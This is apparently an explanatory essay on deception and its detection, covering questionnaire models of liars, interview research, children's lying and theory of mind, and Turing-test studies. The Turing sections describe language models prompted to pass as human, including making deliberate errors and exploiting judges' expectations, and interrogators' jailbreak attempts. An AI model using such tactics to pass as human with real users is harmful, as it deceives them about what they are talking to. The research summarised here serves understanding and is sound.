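In the general model, the questioner wants to accept n kinds of people. She asks yes-or-no questions and accepts exactly those sets of answers that honest people of these kinds would give. A liar of rank d can spot any rule that predicts the answer to one question from the answers to at most d others. He can't see or copy a complete set of accepted answers, so he chooses at random among the sets that fit all the rules he has spotted. His chance of success is

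(number of acceptable sets of answers) / (number of sets that fit the rules he can spot).

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that for any fixed d, this chance shrinks towards zero under the best questionnaire as n grows. It shrinks extremely fast because the number of useful questions can grow exponentially with n, and each added question doubles the number of answer sets the liar must choose from.

The simplest example is a liar of rank 1. Suppose there are six acceptable kinds of people. There are ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, and the questioner asks one question about each division. One particular kind of person is always in the group that answers yes, just as the scholar with all three interests knows every book. Whichever two questions the liar compares, acceptable people give all four combinations of yes and no, so he sees no rule. He has to choose among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets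 of answers, of which six are acceptable.

| Acceptable kinds of people | Questions | Chance that a rank-1 liar succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (the scholars) | 3 | 4/8 = 50% |
| 6 | 10 | 6/1,024 = 0.6% |
| 8 | 35 | 8/2³⁵, about 1 in 4 billion |

These questionnaires are simple to describe but not always the best. For the four kinds of scholar, Glazer and Rubinstein found one with seven questions that reduces the liar's chance to 1 in 3. But adding questions carelessly can help the liar, as in another of their examples, where a fourth question raises his chance from 3 in 4 to 4 in 5.

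### How a liar could beat the questionnaire

A slightly more observant liar, one of rank 2, would notice that the answers about any two of the books determine the answer about the third, and would always succeed.

The liar in the model also never considers what the questions are for. Glazer and Rubinstein acknowledge that if he could infer from the accepted answers what kind of person the questioner wanted, he could probably answer as if he were that person. An applicant who realised that the committee wanted broad interests could pretend to care about law and economics, then say yes to the book that covers both, without knowing the pattern in the answers. This is Kilvington's method again, and it works if the liar can guess the questioner's purpose and knows enough about the person he is pretending to be.

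In the model, honest people never make mistakes, so they always pass, but real people misread questions and forget books. If honest people had a 2% chance of getting each answer wrong, about half of those who took the 35-question version would make at least one mistake and fail.

### Two people and one lunch

Both models give the questioner a reason to ask something the liar hasn't prepared for. Psychologists give similar advice based on different reasoning. Another paper called *Outsmarting the Liars*, a 2011 overview, notes that the signs of lying in behaviour and speech are faint and unreliable, and recommends questions that take more mental effort for liars to answer than for truth-tellers. An unexpected question should do this, since a truth-teller can search her memory for the answer while a liar has to invent one.

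Two liars find it even harder to invent the same answer. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together in a restaurant. Some had, and others were lying. The interviewer saw each person alone and began with opening questions that a liar would expect. The interviewer then asked about the restaurant's layout and the order of events, and asked for a drawing of the room.

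Vrij and colleagues predicted that pairs of liars would agree less than honest pairs, but only on the unexpected questions, and the results supported this. The study's abstract, reprinted in the blog post *What's a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011), reports that the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers by comparing the answers within each pair to the unexpected questions, and that the drawings were especially useful.

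Two liars can agree before their interviews on what they ate at an invented lunch and who paid. Each can then imagine the lunch in detail without contradicting himself. But if they haven't discussed where the door was, they may imagine it in different places, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares their accounts. Honest pairs don't have to plan for this, because they remember the same restaurant.

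The liars could protect themselves by choosing a restaurant where they had eaten together and changing only the date. Their drawings would then match, so the interviewer would have to ask about something specific to that day, such as a dish that had run out.

Even at its best, the method misclassified at least one person in five. Some of those people could have been honest but remembered things differently, since one of them might have sat facing the wall and paid no attention to the room.

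### Questioning one person

When there is only one suspect, the interviewer has no second account to compare, so researchers have looked for differences in how much detail liars and truth-tellers give. In *Sorting the liars from the truth tellers*, 40 people performed five tasks in a room, while 40 others watched them through a window and made up a story about having done five tasks themselves. The interviewer asked four pairs of questions, each made up of an easily expected question followed by one that required a change of perspective in space or time. Research suggests that unexpected questions reduce the detail in everyone's answers, but more so for liars.

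*Interview Tactics*, a guide from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, distinguishes questions about an outcome from questions about the process that led to it. It cites a study in which liars gave more detail than truth-tellers about outcomes but less about process. A liar may have prepared a full account of what he claims to have done without working out how he would have done it.

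Unexpected questions seem less reliable for detecting lies when the event hasn't happened yet. In a 2019 experiment, *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, some participants planned to install a virus on a network computer and others planned to install a presentation program. Someone stopped them before they could do it and interviewed them about their intentions and planning. The liars told a cover story. Neither human coders nor automated analysis found any evidence that liars' answers were less detailed or plausible. The unexpected questions produced longer answers from both groups.

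Earlier research did find a difference, with truth-tellers giving more detail than liars about how they had planned something, though not about what they intended to do. The tasks may help explain the conflicting results. Neither group in the 2019 experiment could remember carrying out the plan, so honest participants had less of an advantage than people who have really been to lunch. The liars had also made a real plan to install something on a computer, and could have borrowed details from it for their cover story. They might have needed to change only the name of the program, which requires much less invention than making up a whole restaurant.

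### From a difference to a judgement

A difference between liars and truth-tellers helps an interviewer only if she can recognise it. Interviewers who asked unexpected questions in a 2018 experiment did no better than chance at judging who was lying. In *Can You Remember What Was in Your Pocket When You Were Stung*, Liu, Granhag and colleagues (2010) found that children's willingness to answer unexpected questions was a clue to whether they were lying. But adults who watched the children answer such questions judged no more accurately than adults who watched them answer expected ones.

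These results are compatible with the 80% from the restaurant study, because that figure came from comparing the answers of two people who claimed to have been in the same place. An interviewer who hears one person describe a restaurant vaguely doesn't know how vague that person would be about one they had really visited. Liars may give less detail on average, but some honest people notice very little and some liars are inventive. With two drawings, she can check whether both people put the bar on the same side.

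A 2017 meta-analysis concluded that questioning designed to make lying harder improves lie detection, but critics have disputed this. If an average accuracy rate combines interviewers' own judgements with classifications that researchers made afterwards by measuring the answers, an interviewer can't use it to predict how well she would detect lies during an interview.

An interviewer with a single suspect can still compare his answers to unexpected questions with his answers to expected ones, which give her some idea of how much he normally says. She can also ask for the same information in two forms, such as a description of the room and then a drawing.

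An honest speaker asked questions like these may be tempted to guess at details she can't remember in order to seem helpful. If she guesses that the bar was on the left and her companion correctly remembers it on the right, they will look as if they made up their story and failed to agree on the room's layout. She would do better to say which parts she remembers and which she doesn't, even though a suspicious interviewer may wonder why she can't remember more.

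## Whether children need second-order beliefs to keep up a lie

Unlike the adults who invented a restaurant lunch, young children are still learning to lie. Psychologists can therefore look for the age at which a child first keeps up a lie and check what else she understands by then. If keeping up a lie requires second-order theory of mind, only children who can reason about what one person thinks another believes should be able to do it.

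### The toy behind the child

Most of this research uses the temptation resistance experiment, which Sears, Rau and Alpert pioneered in 1965. The version for young children usually goes like this:

1. The child sits with her back to a toy. The experimenter tells her not to look at it and leaves the room while a hidden camera records what she does.
2. The experimenter returns and asks whether she turned round and peeked.
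3. The experimenter asks what she thinks the toy is, and perhaps what colour it is.
4. If she names the toy, the experimenter asks how she knew.

Researchers often play a sound as a clue but choose one unrelated to the toy, so a child who hasn't looked is very unlikely to name the toy correctly. They also record the child to see whether the child looks. They can then tell whether a child who denies looking is lying, and whether one who names the toy has given away that they looked or just guessed correctly.

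According to McGill University's *Punishing kids for lying just doesn't work*, 251 children, or 67.5% of participants, peeked in one experiment when the adult left for a minute. Lee (2013) reviews two decades of research in *Little Liars* and reports that most two- and three-year-olds confess when asked, while most children lie from the age of four or five.

Experiments with older children use a quiz instead of a toy. The Psychologist, a British magazine, describes one in which Angela Evans and Kang Lee offered just over 100 people aged 8 to 16 a $10 reward for getting all ten answers right. Two of the questions were impossible, including "Who discovered Tunisia?", and the answers were inside the test booklet. Of the participants, 54% peeked, and 84% of those who peeked denied it. Evans and Lee later asked everyone to promise to tell the truth in their next answer, and some of the liars admitted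 that they had peeked. A child may therefore abandon a lie because she has decided to be honest, so abandoning it doesn't show that she was unable to keep it up.

### Polak and Harris's argument

In 1999, Polak and Harris argued that a child needs more understanding to feign ignorance than to deny having peeked. A denial needs only first-order theory of mind, but a child who pretends not to know what the toy is has to "assess a belief about a belief".

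Arslan, Taatgen and Verbrugge (2017), in *Five-Year-Olds’ Systematic Errors in Second-Order False Belief Tasks*, give an example from outside the laboratory. A boy secretly eats chocolates his mother has told him not to touch. When she comes back, he says he doesn't like chocolate with nuts. He hasn't considered that his mother must not find out he knows about the nuts.

A child might avoid a leak in ways other than the one the argument describes. She fears that the adult will believe she peeked, and that is only a first-order belief. She could learn that naming the toy makes adults think she peeked, without herself considering what they believe about her knowledge. She could also follow a rule, or imagine what she would say if she hadn't looked.

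| What the child thinks | What she has to understand | What might catch her out |
|---|---|---|
| "If I say it's a dog, she'll realise that I know what it is, so she'll work out that I looked." | Second-order beliefs | Blurting out the answer before she has thought |
| "If I say it's a dog, she'll think I looked." | First-order beliefs | A less obvious leak, such as "My sister wouldn't like it, she's scared of dogs" |
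| "I mustn't say what the toy is." | Nothing about the adult's beliefs | The same leak, or being asked about the toy after the adult has shown it to her |
| "What would I say if I hadn't looked?" | What it is like not to know | Forgetting that a child who hadn't looked wouldn't know the colour either |

All four children would say "I don't know" when the adult asks what the toy is. To tell them apart, researchers need either questions that catch only some of them or separate evidence about what each child understands.

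### Denying and keeping up the denial

The 2007 quiz experiment by Talwar and colleagues included a separate test of second-order beliefs. Most of the children who peeked denied it, and some then contradicted the denial when answering follow-up questions. Older children kept their answers more consistent. So did children who scored higher on the belief test, as we would expect from Polak and Harris's argument.

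Talwar and Lee found a similar pattern in 2008 using the toy version with younger children, aged three to eight. Children who understood first-order false beliefs were more likely to deny peeking, and children who understood second-order beliefs were better at keeping up the denial. These two separate links are more persuasive than a single correlation, because a general advantage such as intelligence or a good vocabulary might be expected to help with both denying and keeping up the denial. But keeping up the denial is also harder, and success on any harder test tends to correlate with skills that develop later.

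The children give themselves away mainly by what they say. In an earlier study of three- to seven-year-olds, Talwar and Lee showed adults video clips of children denying that they had peeked. The adults couldn't pick out the liars by their faces and gestures, but could identify most of them by their answers to the later questions.

### Why a correlation can't establish a requirement

Suppose 100 children have peeked and lied, and half of them pass a test of second-order beliefs. The invented figures below show two ways the results might turn out.

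| | Pass the test and keep up the lie | Pass the test but leak | Fail the test but keep up the lie | Fail the test and leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order beliefs are required | 20 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| Second-order beliefs help but aren't required | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The correlation between passing the test and keeping up the lie is exactly 0.5 in both rows, but no child in the first row keeps up the lie without passing the test, while 30 in the second do. To find out whether second-order beliefs are required, a researcher therefore has to check whether any children who fail the test keep up the lie.

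Even these children would not settle the question, because the test misclassifies some children. A child who picks one of two hiding places at random will be right half the time. Another may follow the reasoning in everyday life but lose track of it in a long story. In the experiment by Arslan and colleagues, 72 children aged five and six gave correct second-order answers only 17% of the time. Of the wrong answers, 65% came from first-order reasoning. The children said where a boy would really look for his chocolate, instead of where his sister thought he would look.

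Arslan and colleagues suggest that five-year-olds fail because they have had little practice at this kind of question. In their computer model, a child stores past attempts in memory and reuses the strategy that comes to mind most easily. If that strategy is wrong, she tries reasoning one level higher next time. The boy who mentioned the nuts learns that his strategy was wrong when his mother sends him to his room, even if she doesn't explain why. He might conclude that he has to think about what his mother knows about his knowledge, or just as easily that he should stop talking about chocolate. Either lesson would keep him out of trouble next time, as long as she doesn't ask him anything.

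### Younger children who lie strategically

Children usually pass first-order tests at about four and begin to pass second-order tests one to three years later. If younger children can tell strategic lies, second-order reasoning can't be necessary for all such lies.

In a Chinese experiment, Evans, Xu and Lee (2011) told children aged three to five not to look under a cup. Lifting the cup spilled its contents, leaving evidence for the returning adult to see. By four or five, some children could explain the spill in a way that fitted both the evidence and their denial. In 2012, Fu, Evans and colleagues found that four- and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, were more likely to lie about peeking when no one had seen them do it.

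These children planned their lies around what the adult knew, but they didn't need second-order beliefs to do it. A child who explains a spill has to consider what the adult can see and what the adult will believe about how it happened. Polak and Harris's claim is instead about questions like "What do you think the toy is?", where the child has to hide her own knowledge.

A study by Talwar and Lee in West Africa is a closer test, because it included follow-up questions about the toy. It compared children aged three and four at two schools, one of which, as Trum describes, favoured severe corporal punishment. More of the peekers at the punitive school lied, and they were better at keeping up the lie. Very few children of this age pass second-order tests. Fear of punishment had probably given the pupils at the punitive school more reason to lie and more practice at it, and they had probably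 learned what not to say. But the study compared only two schools, whose pupils may have differed in other ways.

Chandler, Fritz and Hala (1989) argued in *Small-scale deceit* that children can deceive even before about age four. They tested 50 children aged two and a half to five with a hide-and-seek board game in which a puppet left tracks on its way to hide a treasure. Even the youngest used tricks such as wiping away the tracks or laying a false trail.

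Sodian and her colleagues questioned this conclusion in 1991. In their experiments, young children laid false trails as readily for a partner they were supposed to help as for an opponent, which suggests that they enjoyed making tracks more than they cared what anyone would believe. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues describe other research in which children had to point to one of two boxes for a robber who would keep whatever was inside. Three-year-olds typically pointed to the box with the reward, while four-year-olds had no difficulty misleading him.

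### Self-control, memory and planning

Some children may let the truth slip only because they can't stop themselves. Psychologists who stress this point explain lying partly by executive function, the mental skills people use to control their actions. Inhibitory control lets the child hold back the true answer. Working memory lets her keep track of what happened, what she has claimed and what she might say next. Planning helps her choose a first answer that won't cause trouble later.

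There is good evidence that executive function matters for keeping up a lie. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues cite a study in which four-year-olds with better inhibitory control were also better at keeping their answers consistent after peeking. In *Verbal Deception From Late Childhood to Middle Adolescence*, Evans and Lee (2011) left participants aged 8 to 16 alone with the answers to a test, then asked them a series of questions about it. They also measured working memory, inhibitory control and planning. Executive function was related to how sophisticated the participants' lies were, but not to whether they lied.

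Most teenagers can already pass second-order tests, so second-order understanding can't be sufficient for lying well, though it may still be necessary. A teenager who understands what the questioner will infer still has to remember what she has already said.

Executive function may also explain part of the correlation between second-order scores and consistent lying. A child who hears a second-order story has to remember who saw what, keep two people's beliefs in mind and resist saying where the object really is. If she is good at these things, she may do well on the test and also lie consistently, without using second-order reasoning to keep up the lie. Researchers can control for this by measuring executive function separately, but a brief on-screen test measures only some of the skills she needs to keep track of a conversation.

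Theory of mind also keeps developing after children master second-order beliefs. The Romanian study *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* tested whether 196 children aged 9 to 11 understood that people can interpret the same thing differently. In one task, children saw an ambiguous drawing and had to say what two people who knew nothing about it would think it showed. Children who understood this better were more likely to cheat and lie, and were better at keeping up their lies. This understanding could help a liar predict how a particular listener will take her story. For example, a child might lie to a new classmate about having been ill, but not to a teacher who will ask her mother.

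The same study found that deception was also more common among bilingual children and children from better-off families. Bilingualism correlates with lying but is not required for it, so the correlations with theory of mind do not by themselves show that lying requires theory of mind.

### Following children for eight months

Researchers can learn more by testing the same children several times. If an ability helps children lie, those who have it at one visit should lie more at the next than those who don't, even after accounting for how much they lied before.

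*A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children at three visits about four months apart. Each time, the child hid a sticker under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and always looked under the cup the child indicated. The child kept the sticker if the experimenter didn't find it, so the child could win each of the ten rounds by indicating the empty cup.

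| | First visit (average age 3 years 10 months) | Second visit (4 years 3 months) | Third visit (4 years 6 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of lies in ten rounds | 4.55 | 6.21 | 8.43 |
| Children who understood that people can want different things | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Children who understood that someone may not know what they know | 33% | 60% | 89% |
| Children who understood first-order false beliefs | 10% | 30% | 51% |

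Contrary to their expectation, Zhao and colleagues did not find that children who understood false beliefs went on to lie more. Understanding that people want different things predicted more lying at the second visit. Understanding that others may not know what one knows, and having better inhibitory control, seemed to predict more lying at the third visit, though neither result was quite statistically significant.

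The averages give another reason to doubt that children must understand first-order false beliefs to lie. At the third visit, about half of the children failed the false-belief test. Even if every child who passed lied in all ten rounds, those who failed must have lied in nearly seven on average for the overall average to be 8.43. So, unless the test badly underestimated these children, many of them could mislead the experimenter without understanding false beliefs.

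The game may have made this easy, because a child who indicated the empty cup once and kept her sticker had good reason to do it again. Each lie also ended after a single answer. No one asked the children what they knew or tested their second-order beliefs, so the study can't confirm or refute Polak and Harris's claim about feigned ignorance.

The positive findings are also fragile. At the first visit, only eight or nine children failed to understand that people want different things, so that result depends heavily on how those few behaved. Zhao and colleagues also found that children who lied more at the second visit made less progress in understanding how a person with a mistaken belief will feel. They had not expected this, and it may be a chance result from a small sample with many comparisons. An earlier longitudinal study of children who were about four years and eight months old at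 the start found no relation between lying and either theory of mind or executive function. Zhao and colleagues suggest that by this age almost all children have the abilities they need to lie, so differences between them no longer matter.

A longitudinal study can show that children understand second-order beliefs before they can keep up a lie, as we would expect if keeping up a lie required that understanding. But it can't rule out that something else, such as parents talking to their children a lot, helps with both.

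### Teaching honest children about minds

An experiment can rule out such causes by randomly choosing which children learn about other minds. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015), Ding, Wellman and colleagues selected three-year-olds who did not lie in a hiding game, even though they lost the prize by telling the truth. They taught some of these children about mental states, including that people can hold false beliefs, and taught the others about physical concepts. The children who learned about mental states began to lie consistently, and they lied significantly more than the other group. The effect lasted more than a month.

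This is the strongest evidence that theory of mind contributes to lying, because the two groups should have been alike in everything except what they learned. But it isn't evidence that children can learn to lie only in this way. The pupils at the punitive school may have learned from fear of being caught, and the children in the sticker game from winning.

Practicing deception can also improve the abilities that help children lie. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which training children to deceive improved both their theory of mind and executive function. A child who is caught lying learns something about what the adult knew, so she may come to understand other people's beliefs partly by trying to manipulate them.

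The training also concerned how children start to lie, whereas Polak and Harris's claim is about how they keep a lie up. To test that claim, researchers could take children who deny peeking but then name the toy, and teach some of them about second-order beliefs and the others a simple rule such as "never say what the toy was". If both groups then kept the secret when asked about the toy, children would not need second-order beliefs to handle that question. The researchers could then ask whether a sister would like the toy. The rule would not cover that, but a child who had learned to think about what her answer revealed might notice that it could expose her lie.

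### Telling the truth to a suspicious opponent

Rules are harder to rely on when the opponent expects a lie. In the sticker game, a child could win every round by indicating the empty cup. If the experimenter stopped trusting her and looked under the other cup, the child would have to indicate the full one. This would be a misleading truth, like the captured soldier's. Sai, Ding and colleagues reported in *Children's Second-Order Lying* (2018) that young children can tell the truth in order to deceive.

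Such a child seems to reason that the opponent thinks she wants to mislead him and will therefore do the opposite of what she says. But if he distrusts her in every round, she may also learn to indicate the full cup by trial and error, trying it after she loses a few stickers by lying and continuing because it works. Her success over ten rounds would then be no better evidence of second-order reasoning than winning a sticker by lying to a trusting opponent.

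The first round is more informative because the child has not yet had a chance to learn from winning and losing. Suppose she learns before the game starts that one opponent believes whatever children tell him and another thinks children always lie. If she indicates the empty cup to the first and the full cup to the second in that round, she must have used what she knew about each opponent to predict where he would look.

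## The Turing test as a test of modelling the interrogator

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a machine has to pass as human to an interrogator who is trying to identify it. The machine can give itself away by answering badly or by answering too well. The game tests theory of mind if the machine can win only by working out what the interrogator will conclude from each reply, but there may be other ways to win.

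### The wrong sum

Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* begins with a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to decide which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. She can insist that she is the real woman, but Turing notes that this won't help, because the man can say the same. He then asks what would happen if a machine took the man's place. In the version researchers usually use today, a machine and a person both try to convince the interrogator that they are human.

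In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player pauses for about 30 seconds and replies 105,621, but the correct answer is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the mistake, which a person would make by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column.

Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by setting it arithmetic problems, because its answers would be too accurate. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

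The sum is a knowledge trap, like the quiz question about Magellan, and the machine escapes it by feigning ignorance, as some children do. The mistake has to be plausible, and no adult would answer 12.

A machine could pass as human by copying people. If people take half a minute over a certain kind of sum and get one in five wrong, the machine can do the same without considering the interrogator. Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy was to give the answers a person would naturally give, and he doubted that any other strategy would do much better.

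As in the quiz room, copying is safe but not always best. A machine that copied people perfectly would win about half of its games. To win more often, it has to exploit the interrogator's expectations. If she believes that people often make spelling mistakes and machines never do, a machine that misspells more words than a real person will seem more human than the person does.

### The man who pretends to be a woman

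The philosopher Susan Sterrett argued in *Turing's Two Tests for Intelligence* (2000) that Turing's paper contains two different tests, and that other writers had neglected the one based on the man and the woman. In this test, a man and a machine each play many games in which they pretend to be a woman, and researchers compare how often each fools the interrogator. If the man succeeds in 30 games out of 100, a machine that also succeeds in 30 has done as well as he did, even though the interrogator usually caught it. A sharper interrogator would catch both more often, so the comparison depends less on the interrogator's skill than the usual test does.

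In Turing's example, the interrogator asks the man how long his hair is. The man replies that it is shingled, a short style that women wore at the time, and that the longest strands are about nine inches long. Out of habit, he would describe his own hair. He has to notice that this would expose him, hold it back and make up something a woman might say. Sterrett regards this ability to override a habitual answer as a mark of intelligence. The usual test requires it only of the machine, because the human player can answer out of habit.

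She contrasts intelligence with mechanical skill. A test of knot-tying is still fair if the person taking it has practised until they can tie the knot without thinking, but a test of intelligence is worthless if someone has coached them in the answers.

In *The Genius of the 'Original Imitation Game' Test* (2020), Sterrett also analyses television games and how they relate to Turing's tests. One is *To Tell the Truth*, in which a panel questions several people who all claim to be the same person. She complains that other writers have attributed to her views opposite to those she stated, including a historical claim about what Turing meant.

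The man could invent his answer just by imagining a woman's hair. But to see that his usual answer won't work, he needs some idea of what the interrogator would conclude from it. A language model has different habits, mostly those of a helpful assistant, which spells correctly, writes tidy lists and answers every question.

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that could pass the Turing test without thinking. For everything an interrogator could type at every point in an hour's conversation, it stores a sensible reply that his fictional Aunt Bertha would have given. Such a machine would escape every trap without knowing that anyone was questioning it. As Shieber (2007) explains in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the machine would only be relaying Aunt Bertha's intelligence.

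Shieber accepts that this machine is logically possible but argues that it could never exist. Each character of English carries about one bit of information, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of conversations the machine has to store, and they soon exceed what the universe could hold.

| Assumed storage capacity of the universe | Conversation too long for the machine to have stored every version | Time at 200 words a minute |
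|---|---|---|
| 10¹²⁰ bits, an estimate from modern physics | About 80 words | 24 seconds |
| 10²⁰⁰ bits, Shieber's cautious estimate | About 140 words | 42 seconds |
| 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, in case the cautious estimate is far too low | About 800 words | 4 minutes |

An interrogator can try only a few of these conversations, so a machine might happen to have stored the right ones. Shieber deals with this by comparing the test to what computer scientists call an interactive proof. Suppose a friend claims that she can taste the difference between two brands of cola. You toss a coin to choose one, pour it out of her sight and ask her to name it. If she is guessing, her chance of being right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. You can't be certain that she isn't guessing, but more rounds can make the doubt as small as you like.

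The same reasoning applies to conversation. Suppose an interrogator picks k conversations at random, and the machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of them. The chance that a machine able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations would do this well is less than

e^(−k/16).

That is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

The questions have to be as unpredictable as the coin tosses. Shieber points out that if an interrogator asks only about subjects she knows the machine can handle, the transcript will impress an outsider but prove nothing about the machine's general ability. A machine could also pass by sending each question to a hidden person and returning the reply. Block gives the example of a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and plays brilliantly by using each one's moves against the other, although he may know almost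 nothing about chess.

Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, and leaves open whether some other argument shows that a machine could pass without being intelligent. His reply rules out a machine that has stored every answer, but it does not rule out a much smaller program that passes without modelling the interrogator. Such a program could get one sum in five wrong, or imitate the way people chat, without representing anything the interrogator believes.

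### Taking the interrogator out

In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued that the test is a badly designed experiment because its result depends on how good the judge is at spotting differences. They also thought the test encouraged researchers to build machines that trick people.

The computer scientist Hector Levesque likewise complained that the test relies too much on deception. A machine has to pretend to be someone it isn't, and it may get by on jokes and changes of subject. He and his colleagues proposed a different test using questions called Winograd schemas. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it's too big, and the machine has to say what is too big. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. The machine has to choose one of two answers, so jokes and evasion don't help, and nobody has to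 judge whether it sounds human.

These are serious objections to the Turing test as a measure of intelligence. They matter less for measuring how well a machine anticipates a hostile questioner, because that requires a questioner. A machine can correctly answer that the trophy is too big without being able to predict what someone will conclude from its answer.

The complaint about judges' errors is harder to dismiss. An interrogator who pays no attention will mistake the machine for the human about half the time, which is the same result a machine that imitates people perfectly would get. Researchers can check for inattention by including a machine that an attentive interrogator ought to catch.

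### Passing with one word

In *A Minimal Turing Test* (2018), McCoy and Ullman reduced the test to the judge's expectations. They asked people to imagine that they and an intelligent robot were each trying to convince a judge that they were human, and that each could say only one word. The most popular choice was "love". Other participants then judged pairs of the suggested words, and the most successful word was "poop".

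One word leaves no room to show knowledge or reasoning. People who choose "love" are presumably thinking of something humans have and machines lack, but an intelligent robot could think of it too. "Poop" probably works because judges don't expect a robot to say it. McCoy and Ullman interpret these choices with the Rational Speech Act framework. The best word depends on what judges think robots are like, and "poop" would stop working if robots became known for toilet humour.

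### A thousand five-minute games

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted with another participant and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as the human player. They analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages.

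The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Jones and Bergen told the language models that they were about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also supplied the rules of the game and some recent news. In some games, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B an additional persona prompt to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

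| Machine | Undergraduates chose it as the human | Prolific participants chose it as the human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMA with persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA without it | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without it | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Turing predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questioning. Interrogators facing GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt were right only 27% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

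ELIZA served as a check on whether interrogators were paying attention. They chose the real person over it in 77% of games, so they were not just guessing. When they did choose ELIZA, they often did so because it didn't behave as they expected an AI to. One interrogator didn't think an AI would be so rude. Much the same reasoning makes "poop" a good word to choose when trying to seem human.

### What the interrogators asked

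Most interrogators didn't set the kind of trap Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about topics such as opinions, emotions and experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In 19% of games they asked whether the other player was human, and in 13% they checked whether it knew about its surroundings, such as the weather or the game's interface.

Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models can easily imitate human experiences because their training data contain so much writing about things like being in love.

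Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a jailbreak, a message meant to make a model ignore its instructions. Few did either, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these messages exposed the machines or whether skilled interrogators happened to use them. The messages may have worked, because a real person who receives a jailbreak has no instructions to ignore and will probably be puzzled by it, while a model has to recognise the trap and pretend to be puzzled.

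Interrogators also explained their verdicts, most often by mentioning a player's writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). But their verdicts were most accurate when they mentioned what a player didn't know or how a player handled questions, such as always replying with another question. One interrogator identified the human as the player who "didn't know something that any AI should know". So the arithmetic trap still works, and a modern language model has to avoid it on almost every subject.

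Five minutes gives an interrogator little time to detect a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each, all with participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt. Interrogators chose it as the human in 59% of games, compared with 56% for LLaMA and 17% for ELIZA. The conversations had a median of 22 messages, which is still much shorter than a police interview.

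### Who modelled the interrogator

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. In both cases, Jones and Bergen told it that it was in a Turing test and had to convince an interrogator that it was human. Only the persona prompt also described how to behave, and people had to write that description.

Jones and Bergen don't think this undermines the claim that the models passed, because every AI system needs some instructions and developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. But they also conclude that even very capable models "cannot easily infer" what will look human unless someone tells them. Bergen similarly says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able to work out what that takes.

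On this account, people did much of the work of predicting the interrogator before the game began, and they did it partly by trial and error rather than by thinking about interrogators. In an earlier study, Jones and Bergen tried five prompts with seven language models, and kept the prompt and the two models that performed best. A child can learn which cup to indicate in the sticker game in much the same way.

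Block's story about Aunt Bertha also raises the question of whose intelligence the interrogator is meeting. But Aunt Bertha supplied every reply, whereas the persona prompt only describes a character. When an interrogator asked what the player had eaten for lunch, the model had to invent an answer consistent with the character and its earlier replies. It could have done this by imitating how such a person chats, without modelling what the interrogator was beginning to suspect.

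LLaMA with the persona prompt won 65% of its games when the interrogators were Prolific participants, whose average age was 39, but only 45% when they were undergraduates, whose average age was 21. Jones and Bergen think the undergraduates may have benefited from what they had in common with the human players, since they could ask about the latest slang or places to eat on campus. A machine that modelled its interrogator might have avoided playing a young person to people who could easily check the details. But the prompt had told LLaMA what character to play, and it also faced different human opponents in the two groups, so the difference in win rates is weak evidence that it couldn't adapt.

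In a better test, researchers would tell the model about the interrogator instead of about a character. For example, they could say that she is a retired maths teacher who thinks machines have no sense of humour, then see whether the model starts making jokes and getting sums wrong. They could also ask the model to write its own persona prompt and compare the results with those from the prompt Jones and Bergen used.

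The human players also had trouble anticipating the interrogator, apparently because being human didn't tell them what a stranger would take for human. They knew that they had to seem human, but they still lost 73% of their games against GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt. Jones and Bergen suggest that the players might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

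### The machine as judge

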